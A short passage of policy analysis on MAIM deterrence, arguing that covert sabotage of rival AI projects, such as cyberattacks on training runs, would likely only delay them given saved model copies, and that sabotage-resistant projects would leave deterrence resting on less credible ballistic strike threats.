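Covert sabotage carries less risk of war, and it is the part of MAIM that could still work between nuclear powers. It would probably delay a project rather than end it. Barnett notes that developers save many copies of a model during training, so a cyberattack that interrupts a run may destroy only the work done since the last copy, unless it also damages the chips or the copies. States would also improve their defences. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, including cyberattacks, MAIM would depend solely on the threat of ballistic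 attacks. Rivals would be less willing to carry out that threat against a nuclear power than any other.
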